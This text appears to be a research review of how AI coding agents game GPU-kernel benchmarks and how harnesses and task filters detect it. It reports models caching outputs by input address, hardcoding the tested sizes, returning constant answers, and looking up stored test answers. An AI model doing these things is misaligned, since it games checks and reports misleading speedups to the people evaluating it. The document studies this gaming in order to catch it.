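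The same agents also produced fake speedups of similar size. In early runs on the mixture-of-experts kernel, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000x. The harness reused the same input addresses in every call, and an agent had added a cache that stored outputs by address. After the first call, the kernel returned the cached output and still passed the correctness checks. Luo and colleagues then banned such caching and any other shortcut specific to the test samples. An agent that claims caching a result would be useful in practice must report the runtimes with and without it. The final mixture-of-experts kernel has a speedup of 93x.

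Putting new data at the old address distinguishes the genuine result from the fake one, which the size of the speedup would not have done. The indexer still returns the right positions at the same speed, while the kernel with stored outputs returns the answer to the previous input.

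## Programs that are fast only at the tested sizes

Timing a program at many sizes can also reveal that it is fast at the benchmark's sizes but much slower, or wrong, at all others. On a graph of runtime against size, the points lie on two separate lines, and no single scaling exponent describes both. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel is an extreme case, because one extra column in the array would have raised its runtime from about 0.019 ms to at least 2.68 ms.

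Gallego (2026) describes a less blatant case in *Metal-Sci*, a benchmark of scientific programs for Apple's GPUs. The task is a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a cube of numbers into waves. The original program uses the standard fast Fourier transform (FFT), whose work on a line of *N* numbers grows as *N* log *N*. GPT-5.5 wrote separate routines for lines of 32, 64 and 128 numbers, the three sizes that the benchmark measured during the search. For any other length, its program adds up all *N* terms for each of the *N* outputs, so the work grows as *N*².

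The kernel averaged 2.95 times the original's speed on the three tested sizes, but only 0.23 times on a cube with a side of 256. At that size, the direct sum needs about 256/log₂256 = 32 times as much arithmetic per output as the fast algorithm. The answers were still correct, so the kernel would have passed a test at 256 that checked its output but not its speed.

### How often a win fails to carry over

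In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) counted such cases across the 10 tasks in *Metal-Sci* and 12 cryptographic tasks in a new suite, Metal-ZK. Each task has a slow but working starting program, three configurations that the search measures, and a held-out configuration that the harness runs once, at the end. The held-out configuration may differ from the other three in size, in a parameter such as hash width, or in input distribution.

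Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) searched for faster programs, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed results for its last attempt, and wrote a new version. The harness kept the new version only if it scored higher. To compute the score, the harness measured the program's speed as a fraction of the hardware limit in each of the three measured configurations and took the geometric mean. Any wrong answer reduced the score to zero. No prompt encouraged the models to game the benchmark.

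Of 65 searches, 53 ended with a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, 37 of these programs were still correct and at least 5% faster, while the other 16 (30%) failed to meet one or both conditions. With so few cases, the 95% interval for this failure rate is wide, about 20% to 44%, even if we treat the searches as independent.

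Of the 16 programs, 12 lost their speedup on the held-out configuration but were not much slower than the original, running at 0.88 to 1.02 times its speed. One of the others was about three times slower, another was about four times slower, and two gave wrong answers.

Timing noise may account for some of the small losses in *Metal-Sci*. On its heat-equation task, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 beat the original program, so both searches returned the original. Yet its held-out speed relative to itself was measured at 0.86 and 0.82. Four of the suite's seven failures, two each on a magnetism simulation (the Ising model) and a fluid simulation, lie between 0.88 and 1.01, which is within that error. The code for the two by GPT-5.5 also has special branches for the tested sizes, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the timings. Timings in Metal-ZK are more reliable. The score varied by less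 than 1% on three of the four programs that Gallego timed repeatedly.

### Four grades of failure

Gallego sorted the failures by cause into grades A to D. Grade C covers programs that passed the held-out test only because the configuration was in the task description.

| Grade | Cause | Cases | Example | Speedup when tested | Speedup when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the measured case is tuned | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
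| B | The code for an unmeasured case is wrong | 2 | Statistical sampler, Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong answers |
| C | A branch matches the disclosed held-out case | 4, counted as successes | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| D | The method suits only the measured sizes or data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign | The held-out case leaves nothing to gain | 2 | Wave equation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

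The models were often open about grade A. In sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs, every tested configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 described its change as "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in testing but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out case, which used degree 3 and a different number system.

A text search for branches on such values would easily find most of these programs. It would miss another of Opus 4.7's kernels, which has no such branch. The model rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a 16-entry table in each thread. In the tested configurations, each thread calls the routine three times, and the kernel runs 2.10 times as fast as the original. In the held-out configuration, each thread calls it 15 times, so the tables no longer fit in the GPU's registers and the kernel runs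 at 0.34 times the original's speed.

Opus 4.7's grade-B sampler, which draws random points in *d* dimensions, has compiled versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sends every other case to the version for 32. With 24 dimensions, that version processes 32 numbers where only 24 exist, and the spread of the samples is wrong by about ten standard deviations. GPT-5.5 guessed that 24 might come up, wrote a version for it and added a general fallback. Its sampler was 18.6 times as fast as the original on the held-out case. The other grade-B program, by Gemini, had a 36.5x speedup but contained a constant that was wrong by 5 in about 9 billion, in code that no tested configuration ran.

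The bucket task, graded D, sorts points on a curve into buckets and adds up each bucket. The tested data spread the points evenly, but in the held-out data one bucket received about 38% of them. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to one thread, which added that bucket's points one at a time.

An average over sizes can hide this kind of overfitting, so a tester should look at each size separately. On the Ising task, Opus 4.7's program had an average speedup of 1.13 although it was 4% slower on the two larger grids. To reach that average, it must have been about 57% faster on the smallest grid.

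An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, assigned the grades, and Gallego reviewed them. A second AI auditor, which had not seen the grades, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. It attributed two of the three grade-D failures, Opus 4.7's Ising and fluid programs, to noise. The heat-equation timings make that explanation plausible.

The shortcut also varies from run to run. When Gallego repeated the sumcheck search, Opus 4.7 again lost speed on the held-out case (0.89), but this time because it had tuned the arithmetic for only one number system. A repeat of the multiplication search found no speedup.

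### Hiding the held-out configuration

Three of Metal-ZK's task descriptions mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration. The Keccak description named the hash variant that the final test would use, and Gemini wrote a branch for it. The four grade-C programs count among the 37 successes, so the 30% figure excludes them. Adding them and removing the two benign cases gives 18 of 53 wins (34%) that depended on the tested or disclosed configurations.

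Gallego then ran new searches on these three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once without the held-out details. Four of the nine programs written with the details had a branch for the held-out configuration. None of those four model and task pairs produced such a branch when the details were removed.

The effect on speed was less clear than the disappearance of the branches. Seven of the nine programs passed the held-out test with the details and eight without them. Gemini's Keccak program had a speedup of 11.01 on the held-out hash even when the description didn't name it, because the variants share most of their computation. In Kyber, a lattice-cryptography task, changing the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around) alters more of the computation, and GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the description no longer named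 the held-out modulus. On the same task, however, Opus 4.7 went from a wrong answer to a speedup of 2.29, and Gemini rose from 0.54 to 2.17. Each condition had only one search, so differences of this size could be chance.

Removing the details does not help if a model can guess them. In one of the new searches, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for a 32-byte hash width that nobody had mentioned, probably because 32 bytes is a standard size. The model also tuned the other widths, so the program really was about 20.8 times faster.

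Gallego therefore recommends held-out values that a program cannot list in advance, and proves a bound for this case. Suppose the benchmark draws *N* configurations at random to measure, no single configuration has a probability above μ, and a program has special branches for at most *L* of them. If a branch can change the score by at most σ, the measured score exceeds the program's true average by an expected amount of no more than

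2σ*L*√(μ/*N*).

If a benchmark uses only a few standard moduli, μ is large and the bound allows a lot of inflation. If it instead draws a size evenly from 100,000 possibilities, the chance of drawing one of a program's ten special sizes is 1 in 10,000. The bound does not cover branches on a range of sizes, such as all sizes up to 128, or methods that suit only one kind of data.

Testing at unusual sizes is a simple approximation to this. GPT-5.5's programs had fast paths only for powers of two, so the held-out grids for the Ising and fluid tasks, with sides of 1,536 and 192, did not trigger them.

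### Held-out sizes with no room for improvement

A real improvement can also fail to show up on a held-out size if the original program already runs close to the hardware limit there. Such sizes have a speedup cap close to 1. The cap is 1/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the maximum speed that the original reaches.

Opus 4.7's program for the wave equation had an average speedup of 1.26x, mostly from a small grid where arithmetic was the bottleneck. On the held-out grid, the original program already ran at 97% of the limit set by memory bandwidth, so the largest possible speedup was about 1.03x, below the 5% gain needed to count as a success. The 97% figure is approximate because the grid's 25 megabytes of data only just exceed the chip's cache. In the other benign case, a Fourier transform in whole-number arithmetic, Gemini's version had a speedup of 1.40x in testing but only 1.01x on a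 held-out length of about a million, where memory bandwidth limits both programs.

The same calculation shows that saturation does not explain GPT-5.5's FFT result. Its kernel ran at 0.23 times the original's speed and reached 8.5% of the hardware limit, so the original reached about 37%, and a better kernel could have achieved a speedup of up to 2.7x. On the fluid task, the original reached about 81%, so the maximum speedup was about 1.23x. Gemini achieved 1.16x, so saturation does not explain Opus 4.7's failure on that task either, although the failure could still be noise.

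It is better to calculate the cap before choosing the held-out size. If the original is already within a few percent of the floor, the test cannot distinguish a general improvement from a specialised one.

### What the task promises about size

Researchers disagree about whether a program that works only at the tested sizes is cheating. Zhang and colleagues keep array shapes fixed in KernelBench-Verified and change only the input values, because specialising a kernel to one shape is a normal optimisation. If a loop's length is fixed at 64 when the kernel is compiled, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep intermediate values in registers. Their example is a GPT-5.5 kernel that fuses several operations across 64 channels and runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With more than 64 channels, it would skip the extra ones without raising an error.

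This position assumes the caller guarantees the shape. That is reasonable for a company that runs one model with fixed layer sizes, since it gains nothing from speed at other sizes. Even then, a kernel should reject an unsupported shape with an error instead of returning a wrong answer.

Gallego tells the model in his task descriptions that the caller may use any valid configuration, and instructs it to read sizes and other parameters at runtime. Robust-kbench, the benchmark that Lange and colleagues built for their follow-up to the AI CUDA Engineer, also tests kernels in more than one configuration. On this view, the reference defines an operation that the kernel has to perform in every configuration the reference supports.

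The two assumptions can lead to opposite verdicts on nearly the same code. In an image model from KernelBench, a GPT-5.5 kernel adds up only the first 128 terms of each sum. That matches the benchmark's configuration, but the reference program defaults to 512 terms, so the kernel would skip three quarters of them at the default setting. Two AI reviewers called this a hack, which was understandable because they had been instructed to ask whether a kernel was correct beyond the tested shapes. Zhang and colleagues overruled them. Opus 4.7's sampler also has a fixed size built in, and it received a grade B.

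Grade A is harder to judge because GPT-5.5's FFT kernel returns correct answers at 256, and ordinary numerical libraries also have fast paths for common sizes. The claim of a 2.95-fold speedup is misleading because it omits the sizes it applies to. The slowdown at 256 was also unnecessary, since the kernel would have run at about the original's speed there if it had kept the original algorithm for other lengths.

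A harness can catch the fake ReLU kernel by timing it at other shapes, where the speedup disappears. Zhang and colleagues also argue that tests with other shapes cannot catch the kernel, because it computes ReLU correctly at every other shape, but this is true only if the harness checks answers and not runtime. In Gallego's study, eight of the nine grade-A programs gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original.

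### Kernels that are fast only when tested alone

A held-out test can also change where a kernel runs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from Weco AI, did this for 43 KernelBench tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the paper in full.

AI agents spent 100 rounds improving each kernel and were shown only how much faster it ran on its own. The researchers then used the finished kernel to train a complete neural network and measured the training speed. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel alone was faster than PyTorch but training failed or was no faster. This happened in 73.8% of cases. On ten programming-contest problems, where the agents saw some of the test cases and the final score used all of them, the rate was 46.8%.

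Longer searches widened the gap on the kernel tasks. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a gain in training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 57.8 points after 100 rounds.

The 73.8% figure probably overestimates cheating. If an operation takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which timing noise can hide. The study allows no margin for noise, so a training speedup of exactly 1.0 counts as hacking. Training also needs gradients, which KernelBench's reference programs do not require the kernel to compute, so a legitimate kernel could fail the hidden test for that reason alone.

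The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of hacking. The kernel figure fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when every new best score triggered a review. Reviews after a random 15% of rounds lowered it to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of rounds did not lower it, so part of the improvement may be chance. On the contest problems, reviewing every new best score raised the figure from 44.1% to 64.8%.

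Zhao and colleagues built *SpecBench* from 30 tasks in which agents write software, such as a database or a compiler, from a written specification. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

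Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used the training test on an agent that rewrites its own code. The rewriting process kept changes that raised hidden scores on other kinds of task, and it never measured hacking. The hacking rate still fell, from 21 to 12 of 38 combinations of kernel and network (55% to 32%). Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which change was responsible. It may have been an instruction, added to every coding prompt, that told the model that data it cannot see will determine the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise.

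## Benchmark tasks whose outputs barely vary

A program can cheat on some tasks even if the harness times programs correctly and draws new random inputs for every call. If the correct output is nearly the same for every input, a program can ignore its input and return a fixed answer, and the harness will accept it because it is within the tolerance. The program skips almost all of the reading and arithmetic, so its speedup can be very large. A benchmark's maintainers can find such tasks by running the reference alone, before anyone submits a program.

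### Three ways an output can collapse

An output has collapsed variance if it hardly changes between random seeds, if it hardly changes between array positions, or if all its values fit in a range smaller than the tolerance. Each case needs its own measurement and lets a different shortcut pass.

| Where the output collapses | How to measure it on the reference | Shortcut that passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
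| Across seeds | Standard deviation of each output element over several seeds | Return the answer from an earlier run | Mean squared error between two large random arrays |
| Across positions | Standard deviation along each axis of one output | Compute one element and copy it along the axis | Means of many long rows whose common level changes with the seed |
| Into a small range | Largest absolute value in the output, compared with the tolerance | Return zeros | Softmax of a long row |

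Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. If a row has 16,384 numbers from a standard normal distribution, the average share is 0.00006 and the largest is usually about 0.002. The shares can differ by a factor of several thousand, but an answer of all zeros is wrong by only about 0.002 at most, so it passes if the harness allows an absolute error of 0.01.

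### Averages of many random numbers

Averaging is the most common cause of collapse across seeds. Suppose a task averages *n* independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent numbers add up, so the sum has variance *n*. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves 1/*n*. The standard deviation of the mean is therefore

1/√*n*.

For large *n*, the mean is close to normally distributed. If the absolute tolerance is 0.01, a program that always returns zero passes with probability

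2Φ(0.01√*n*) − 1,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*. If the task has several independent outputs, all of them have to pass, so the probability for sixteen outputs is the sixteenth power of the probability for one.

| Numbers averaged | Standard deviation of the mean | Zero passes, one output | Zero passes, sixteen outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% | Almost never |
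| 10,000 | 0.01 | 68% | 0.2% |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 95% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | Almost always | Almost always |

Repeating the comparison with several seeds helps only in the middle of this range. With 10,000 numbers and one output, a program that always returns zero has about a 15% chance of passing on five independent seeds. An agent that makes 40 attempts, each with fresh seeds, would almost certainly pass at least once. With a million numbers, the tolerance is ten standard deviations wide, and no realistic number of seeds would expose the program.

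Returning a stored answer does slightly worse than returning zero because the stored answer has its own random error. Two independent means of 10,000 numbers differ by less than 0.01 about 52% of the time. This explains what Li and colleagues observed when their model learned to store results by input address. The harness should have rejected an old answer to a new input, but in a few cases the old and correct answers differed by less than the tolerance.

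A task's output can be far from zero and still barely vary. The mean squared error between two independent arrays of a million standard normal numbers is about 2, and it varies by only about 0.003 from seed to seed. A program that returns 2 without reading either array passes more than 99.9% of the time. Comparing outputs across seeds would find this task, which a check for small outputs would miss.

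Enlarging a task so that launch overhead no longer dominates its runtime, as KernelBench v0.1 did, can make its outputs vary even less. If each average covers 100 times as many numbers, its standard deviation falls tenfold. For a single output, this can raise the chance that an answer of zero passes the check from 68% to near certainty. Enlarging the batch is safer because more independent outputs make a fixed answer less likely to pass.

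Averaging over many values can also hide ordinary mistakes. One KernelBench task calculates the hinge loss, a penalty used in training classifiers, over a 32,768 by 32,768 array of predictions. The reference multiplies each prediction by its column's target, which is +1 or −1, and averages the penalties. Zhang and colleagues found that a kernel written by the language model Kimi K2.6 used the row's target instead. The kernel had a speedup of 8.3 and passed all their hidden tests.

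Both versions average the same list of targets, multiplied by predictions that average about one half in either direction. On the standard test data, the two results therefore typically differ by about 0.00001, a hundredth of the absolute tolerance of 0.001. On a 10 by 10 array, the typical difference would be about 0.04, so the harness would usually have caught the mistake. Running a small test for correctness alongside the large one for timing would avoid the conflict between the two purposes.

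### Constants that do not depend on size

An algebraic identity makes some outputs the same for all inputs of a given size. The outputs of a softmax add up to 1, so their mean over a row of *n* numbers is always 1/*n*. A task that ends with this mean gives the same answer for every input with rows of that length, however the random data is generated.

Other outputs are constant only because of the test data. If a task subtracts 2 from its input and applies ReLU, inputs between 0 and 1 always give zero. Standard normal inputs give zero about 98% of the time. The maintainers can repair this task by choosing inputs on both sides of 2.

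### METR's filters

In February 2025, METR removed tasks of all these kinds from KernelBench before using it to measure how well AI models write kernels. It applied three filters to the reference outputs:

- The output lies entirely between −0.01 and 0.01.
- The output changes too little across seeds, so a stored answer could pass.
- The output is too uniform along the axes of the array, which makes the task unrealistically easy to optimise.

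The filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports 43, and neither source explains the difference. The removed tasks included the mean of a softmax, ReLU applied outside its useful range, and loss functions and means over large inputs.

METR repaired some tasks that would otherwise have failed. It varied the model weights, and it gave the inputs of some loss functions a random variance. Randomizing the variance works well for mean squared error. If the standard deviation of the inputs varies between 0.5 and 2, the expected answer varies between 0.5 and 8. Randomizing the variance does little for a plain mean of numbers centred on zero, because the answer stays near zero whatever their variance, so that task needs inputs with a random mean.

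METR removed tasks with small outputs because rounding errors are likely to dominate such outputs. This holds for a small number left over when large numbers cancel, but a softmax output of 0.00006 can be accurate to several digits in 32-bit arithmetic. The problem with softmax is the absolute tolerance of 0.01, which METR's own correctness test also used. METR acknowledges that a tighter tolerance would be closer to real applications, that many removed tasks could be repaired, and that it probably missed some flawed ones.

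### The filters in robust-kbench

In the paper that introduced robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues adapted METR's filters and applied them to 200 KernelBench tasks, the single operations and short chains. They excluded a task if it met any of five conditions:

1. Every output value lies between −0.01 and 0.01.
2. The output's standard deviation is below 0.01 across different seeds for the model weights and inputs.
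3. The output is too uniform along an axis.
4. The output varies by less than 0.01 across different seeds for the inputs alone.
5. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judges that the reference is inefficient or does work that does not affect the result.

Varying only the inputs can expose a task whose output depends on the weights but hardly on the inputs. This test flagged three tasks that had passed when both weights and inputs were varied.

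The exclusions lowered the team's average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49, but most of the excluded tasks had outputs that varied normally, so the fall can't be attributed to collapsed outputs alone.

| Reason for exclusion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Inefficient reference only | 62 |
| Collapsed output only | 14 |
| Both | 12 |
| Total | 88 |

Inefficient references were therefore the only reason for 70% of the exclusions. The paper does not report how much each cause contributed to the fall in speedup, and task counts are a poor guide because a few extreme speedups can dominate an average. If 3.13 is an ordinary mean over all 200 tasks, removing a single kernel with a speedup of 123.6 lowers it to about 2.52, which accounts for more than a third of the fall. Also removing the diagonal-matrix kernel, with its legitimate speedup of 51, lowers the mean to about 2.28, so these two tasks would account for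 about half of the fall.

### A speedup of 123.6 from a softmax over one number

The task behind the 123.6-fold speedup begins with a transposed convolution, an operation that image and video models use to enlarge their data. It averages the result over all channels, which leaves one number at each position, and adds a bias. It then applies softmax across the channels, applies tanh, and multiplies by a fixed scaling factor.

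Since only one channel is left, the softmax divides a number's exponential by itself, so it always gives 1. The final output is tanh(1), or about 0.76, times the scaling factor. The convolution's input data and weights don't affect it.

The kernel that Lange and colleagues reprint writes tanh(1) times the scaling factor to every position. It looks as if it does the full calculation because its source first loops over the input channels and filter positions, averages the results and adds the bias, but it never uses that average. A comment in the code explains that the softmax of a single value is always 1. An optimising compiler can delete a calculation whose result is never used, which probably explains why the kernel runs so fast despite containing so much code.

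This kernel gives the right answer for any ordinary input, not just the test data, though Lange and colleagues call it a cheating kernel that exploits a loophole. The filters for changes across seeds, uniformity and the effect of the inputs all flagged the task. The filter for small outputs did not, because the output is a constant well away from zero.

### Three tasks whose answer is always zero

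Zhang and colleagues ran the reference implementation of all 250 KernelBench tasks with three seeds on each of four kinds of input: the standard data, the same data multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and negated. They looked for tasks whose output stayed the same across seeds for all four kinds of input.

With standard data alone, the search also flagged a larger number of harmless tasks, mostly deep networks with untrained weights whose outputs were too small to distinguish from rounding error. Testing on rescaled inputs ruled these tasks out, because the output of each one varied on at least one rescaled input. Only three tasks remained, all chains of operations.

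| Task number | Operations | Why the output is zero | PyTorch runtime | GPT-5.5 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Convolution, group normalization, mean | Normalization makes the mean of each group zero | 1.54 ms | 71 |
| 80 | Matrix product, row maximum, subtraction of the mean, GELU | A single number is its own mean | 0.386 ms | 34 |
| 83 | Convolution, group normalization, minimum with 0, clamp to between 0 and 1, dropout | Only 0 is both at most 0 and at least 0 | 4.27 ms | 235 |

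Group normalization splits the channels into groups, subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Dropout, which sets random elements to zero during training, leaves an array of zeros unchanged.

GPT-5.5 recognised all three identities and returned zeros. Zhang and colleagues excluded the tasks because these speedups measure analysis of the task rather than skill in writing kernels. On the remaining 97 chains, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup was 0.85. Adding the three back would raise it to about 0.98, which would make kernels that are slower than PyTorch on average look almost as fast. The geometric mean reduces the effect of these outliers. In an ordinary mean over 100 tasks, the three speedups alone would contribute 3.4 to the mean.

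According to *CudaForge* (2025), which examined the published solutions, Task 83 also produced the highest speedup that Li and colleagues reported for CUDA-L1, 120.3-fold. Without this task, CUDA-L1's average speedup would fall from 3.55 to about 2.37 on the 100 chains of operations, and from 3.12 to about 2.65 over all 250 tasks. *CudaForge* also points out that nine of CUDA-L1's ten fastest solutions contain no custom CUDA kernel.

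Filters can miss even an output this simple. Task 83 outputs an array of zeros, which should have triggered Lange and colleagues' output filters, but they list the task as having an inefficient reference and no problem with its output. They still excluded it because the language model had flagged it.

### Thresholds and tolerances

A threshold of 0.01 is meaningful only relative to the harness's tolerance. For a single output that varies by 0.005, a constant usually passes at a tolerance of 0.01 but almost always fails at 0.00001, because the variation is then 500 times the tolerance. Lange and colleagues required a precision of 0.00001 when translating PyTorch code into kernels, so their filters could exclude tasks on which this correctness test would have caught a constant. A better rule is to divide the measured variation by the tolerance and reject the task if the ratio is small.

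For a plain average, tightening the tolerance tenfold has the same effect as averaging a hundredth as many numbers. With a million numbers, an output of zero passes 68% of the time at a tolerance of 0.001 and 8% of the time at 0.0001.

Tight tolerances also reject legitimate kernels. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single operations for which GPT-5.5 had a correct kernel fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although the kernels were no faster, because the stricter test mostly removed operations that combine many numbers. Parallel programs accumulate more rounding error on these operations, and GPT-5.5's kernels for them tended to be slow. Averaging is one of these operations, so the tasks that most need a tight tolerance are often the ones where legitimate kernels have the most trouble meeting it.

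A relative tolerance avoids part of this conflict. *KernelFoundry*, an Intel project that uses language models to write kernels, divides each error by the size of the correct value and requires 99% of the output values to be within 1%. An output of all zeros then fails on softmax, because every error is 100%. The fastest published AI CUDA Engineer kernels for 229 tasks had passed a looser test, and 53 of them failed *KernelFoundry*'s. But a relative tolerance does not help in the earlier mean squared error example, where the constant 2 is usually wrong by less than 0.2%.

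### Repairing tasks instead of removing them

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab objected to removing so many tasks. For KernelBench v0.1, it replaced a task only if no repair was possible. It kept some tasks that METR had flagged for large reductions or redundant operations because they reflected normal use or tested a difficult edge case. The lab gives classification as an example of normal use. A network that sorts images into a thousand classes often ends with a softmax, and most of its outputs are correctly close to zero.

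The lab repaired most of the others. Among the single operations, it corrected loss functions that summed where they should have averaged, and tasks that multiplied their inputs by factors so small that the outputs barely varied. It replaced two tasks, the product of an array and the cosine-similarity loss, which Lange and colleagues had also flagged for outputs that barely varied.

In the chains, the lab moved operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax after a global mean, which gave only ones in the case of the 123.6-fold speedup, or a convolution that enlarged the data before pooling shrank it again. The lab also restored missing layers and, in complete networks, gave the biases a larger variance. It wanted each output to vary with the input and stay within the range the tolerance was designed for.

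This approach keeps more of the benchmark, but it depends on finding every flaw. Zhang and colleagues' tasks appear to have the enlarged inputs of v0.1, yet they still found the three tasks that always return zero.

*KernelFoundry* has different objections to the filters of Lange and colleagues. One is that the test for uniformity along an axis is too strict for short axes. If an axis has only two positions, two unrelated values can be close by chance. A pair of independent standard normal values has a standard deviation below 0.01 about 1% of the time. A filter that checked 100 independent pairs and flagged the task if any pair was too uniform would flag random outputs 68% of the time. This matters little for the KernelBench exclusions, because only three of the 88 tasks failed the uniformity test and no other.

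The objection to the language-model filter affects far more tasks. *KernelFoundry* reports that the model was sometimes wrong about which references were inefficient, and argues that an inefficient reference is no reason to remove a task, since every system has the same chance to improve on it. That argument is fair for comparing systems with each other, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how much faster the kernels would make real software, where nobody would use such a slow reference.

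*KernelFoundry* would remove 27 of the 250 tasks, leaving 223, if it used only the tests for small outputs, changes across seeds and the effect of the inputs. METR removed 45. For its own experiments, *KernelFoundry* instead followed the exclusions of Lange and colleagues so that its results would be comparable with theirs.

### When a constant is the right answer

Compilers routinely replace a calculation with its result when they can work out the result in advance, which is called constant folding. This is valid if the result is the same for every input and parameter setting the program has to support. The kernel with the 123.6-fold speedup meets this condition for ordinary numbers, so the program is correct and the flaw is in the task. A program that returns zero for the mean of a million random numbers fails the condition, because adding 1 to every input raises the right answer by 1 and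 the program still returns zero.

Of the three zero tasks, 80 and 83 have a constant output whatever the input or weights, but task 23 relies on default parameter values. Zhang and colleagues say that all three are constant regardless of input or weights. In task 23, group normalization multiplies each normalized channel by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. In an untrained network, every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, so the final mean is zero. Training changes both. Once channels in the same group have different scales, their contributions no longer cancel and the mean depends on the input.

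A search for constant outputs should therefore change the learned parameters as well as the inputs. Changing the random seed is not enough, because PyTorch initializes these scales to 1 and offsets to 0 regardless of the seed.

*daVinci-kernel* (2026) presents the shortcut for the operations in task 83 as a successful optimisation. It describes a language model trained to select and apply techniques from a library of written "skills". A minimum value of 0 makes the whole output zero, so the model used one of these skills to skip the convolution and normalization, achieving a speedup of 2.0. A competing model also filled the output with a constant, but it still ran the two slow operations first and gained only 7%.

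The faster program checks that the minimum value is 0 before it takes the shortcut, which is good practice. But as printed, its fallback for other values leaves out the minimum step and always clamps to between 0 and 1, so it would return wrong answers. The slower program fills the output with the smaller of the minimum and maximum values, which is right for any setting.

A benchmark full of tasks whose outputs barely vary would reward little besides finding work that cannot affect the result. This is a useful habit for a programmer, and a model that learns it may write better software, but the size of the reward is almost arbitrary. The same insight gave speedups of 2.0, 120.3 and 235 times in three different studies. *CUDA Agent*, which trains a language model to write kernels, therefore filters its tasks before training, dropping any whose outputs for different inputs are constant or too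 close to tell apart. This is one of several filters that left it with 6,000 training tasks.

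## Checking whether a program's output depends on its input

Removing tasks with constant outputs only fixes the flaws that a benchmark's maintainers find, so a harness should also test each submission. It can run the submission and the reference program on the same random inputs and compare how much their outputs vary. If the reference's outputs change with the input but the submission's hardly change, the submission is probably ignoring its input.

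### The variance ratio

For each element of the output, the harness calculates the variance over all the runs, once for the candidate and once for the reference. It then adds up the variances over all elements and divides:

*R* = (total variance of the candidate) / (total variance of the reference).

A correct program differs from the reference only by rounding, so *R* is normally very close to 1. A program that always returns the same answer has *R* = 0. The tested program and the reference need the same inputs, so that an unusual draw affects both variances equally. If each received its own ten random inputs, *R* for a single output could fall anywhere from about 0.25 to 4 by chance alone.

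The harness can also calculate the ratio over positions, using the variance along one axis of a single output. This catches a program that computes one row and copies it into all the others. Its output changes with every seed, so the first ratio can look normal, but the variance along the copied axis is zero.

The ratio is more informative than any fixed threshold because correct outputs differ so much in scale. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) describes a KernelBench task that applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The correct outputs average 0.0000025, with a standard deviation of about 0.0000007. The official check accepts an error of 0.01, so a program that returns zeros passes every trial. A rule requiring a standard deviation of at least 0.01 would flag a correct softmax along with the fake, but the ratio is 1 for the correct program and 0 for the fake.

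The table gives the ratio for some simple candidates, assuming an absolute tolerance of 0.01.

| Task and test data | Candidate | Passes the tolerance check | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1 | Returns zeros | Always | 0 |
| Mean of a million standard normal numbers | Returns an earlier answer | Almost always | 0 |
| Mean of a million standard normal numbers | Averages only the first 100,000 | 99.9% of the time | About 10 |
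| ReLU of standard normal numbers | Returns zeros | Never | 0 |
| ReLU of numbers between 0 and 1 | Returns its input | Always | 1 |

A ratio far above 1 is also suspicious. The program that averages a tenth of the numbers does about a tenth of the work, and its answer varies too much because its sample is smaller. On the standard test data, the method misses GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel (last row), which has a speedup of 374, because the kernel's answers there are correct and its ratio is therefore perfect.

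### When the ratio adds to a tolerance check

On most tasks, the ratio adds nothing to the usual comparison with the reference. Suppose the candidate is within the tolerance τ on every run, and the reference's outputs have a typical standard deviation *s*. The candidate's errors then have a standard deviation of at most τ, so its outputs must have one of at least *s* − τ. In terms of the ratio,

√*R* ≥ 1 − τ/*s*.

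If the outputs vary by ten times the tolerance, any program that passes has a ratio of at least 0.81, so the variance test catches nothing more. If they vary by less than the tolerance, a program can pass with a ratio of 0. The test is therefore useful mainly on tasks with collapsed outputs that the maintainers have overlooked.

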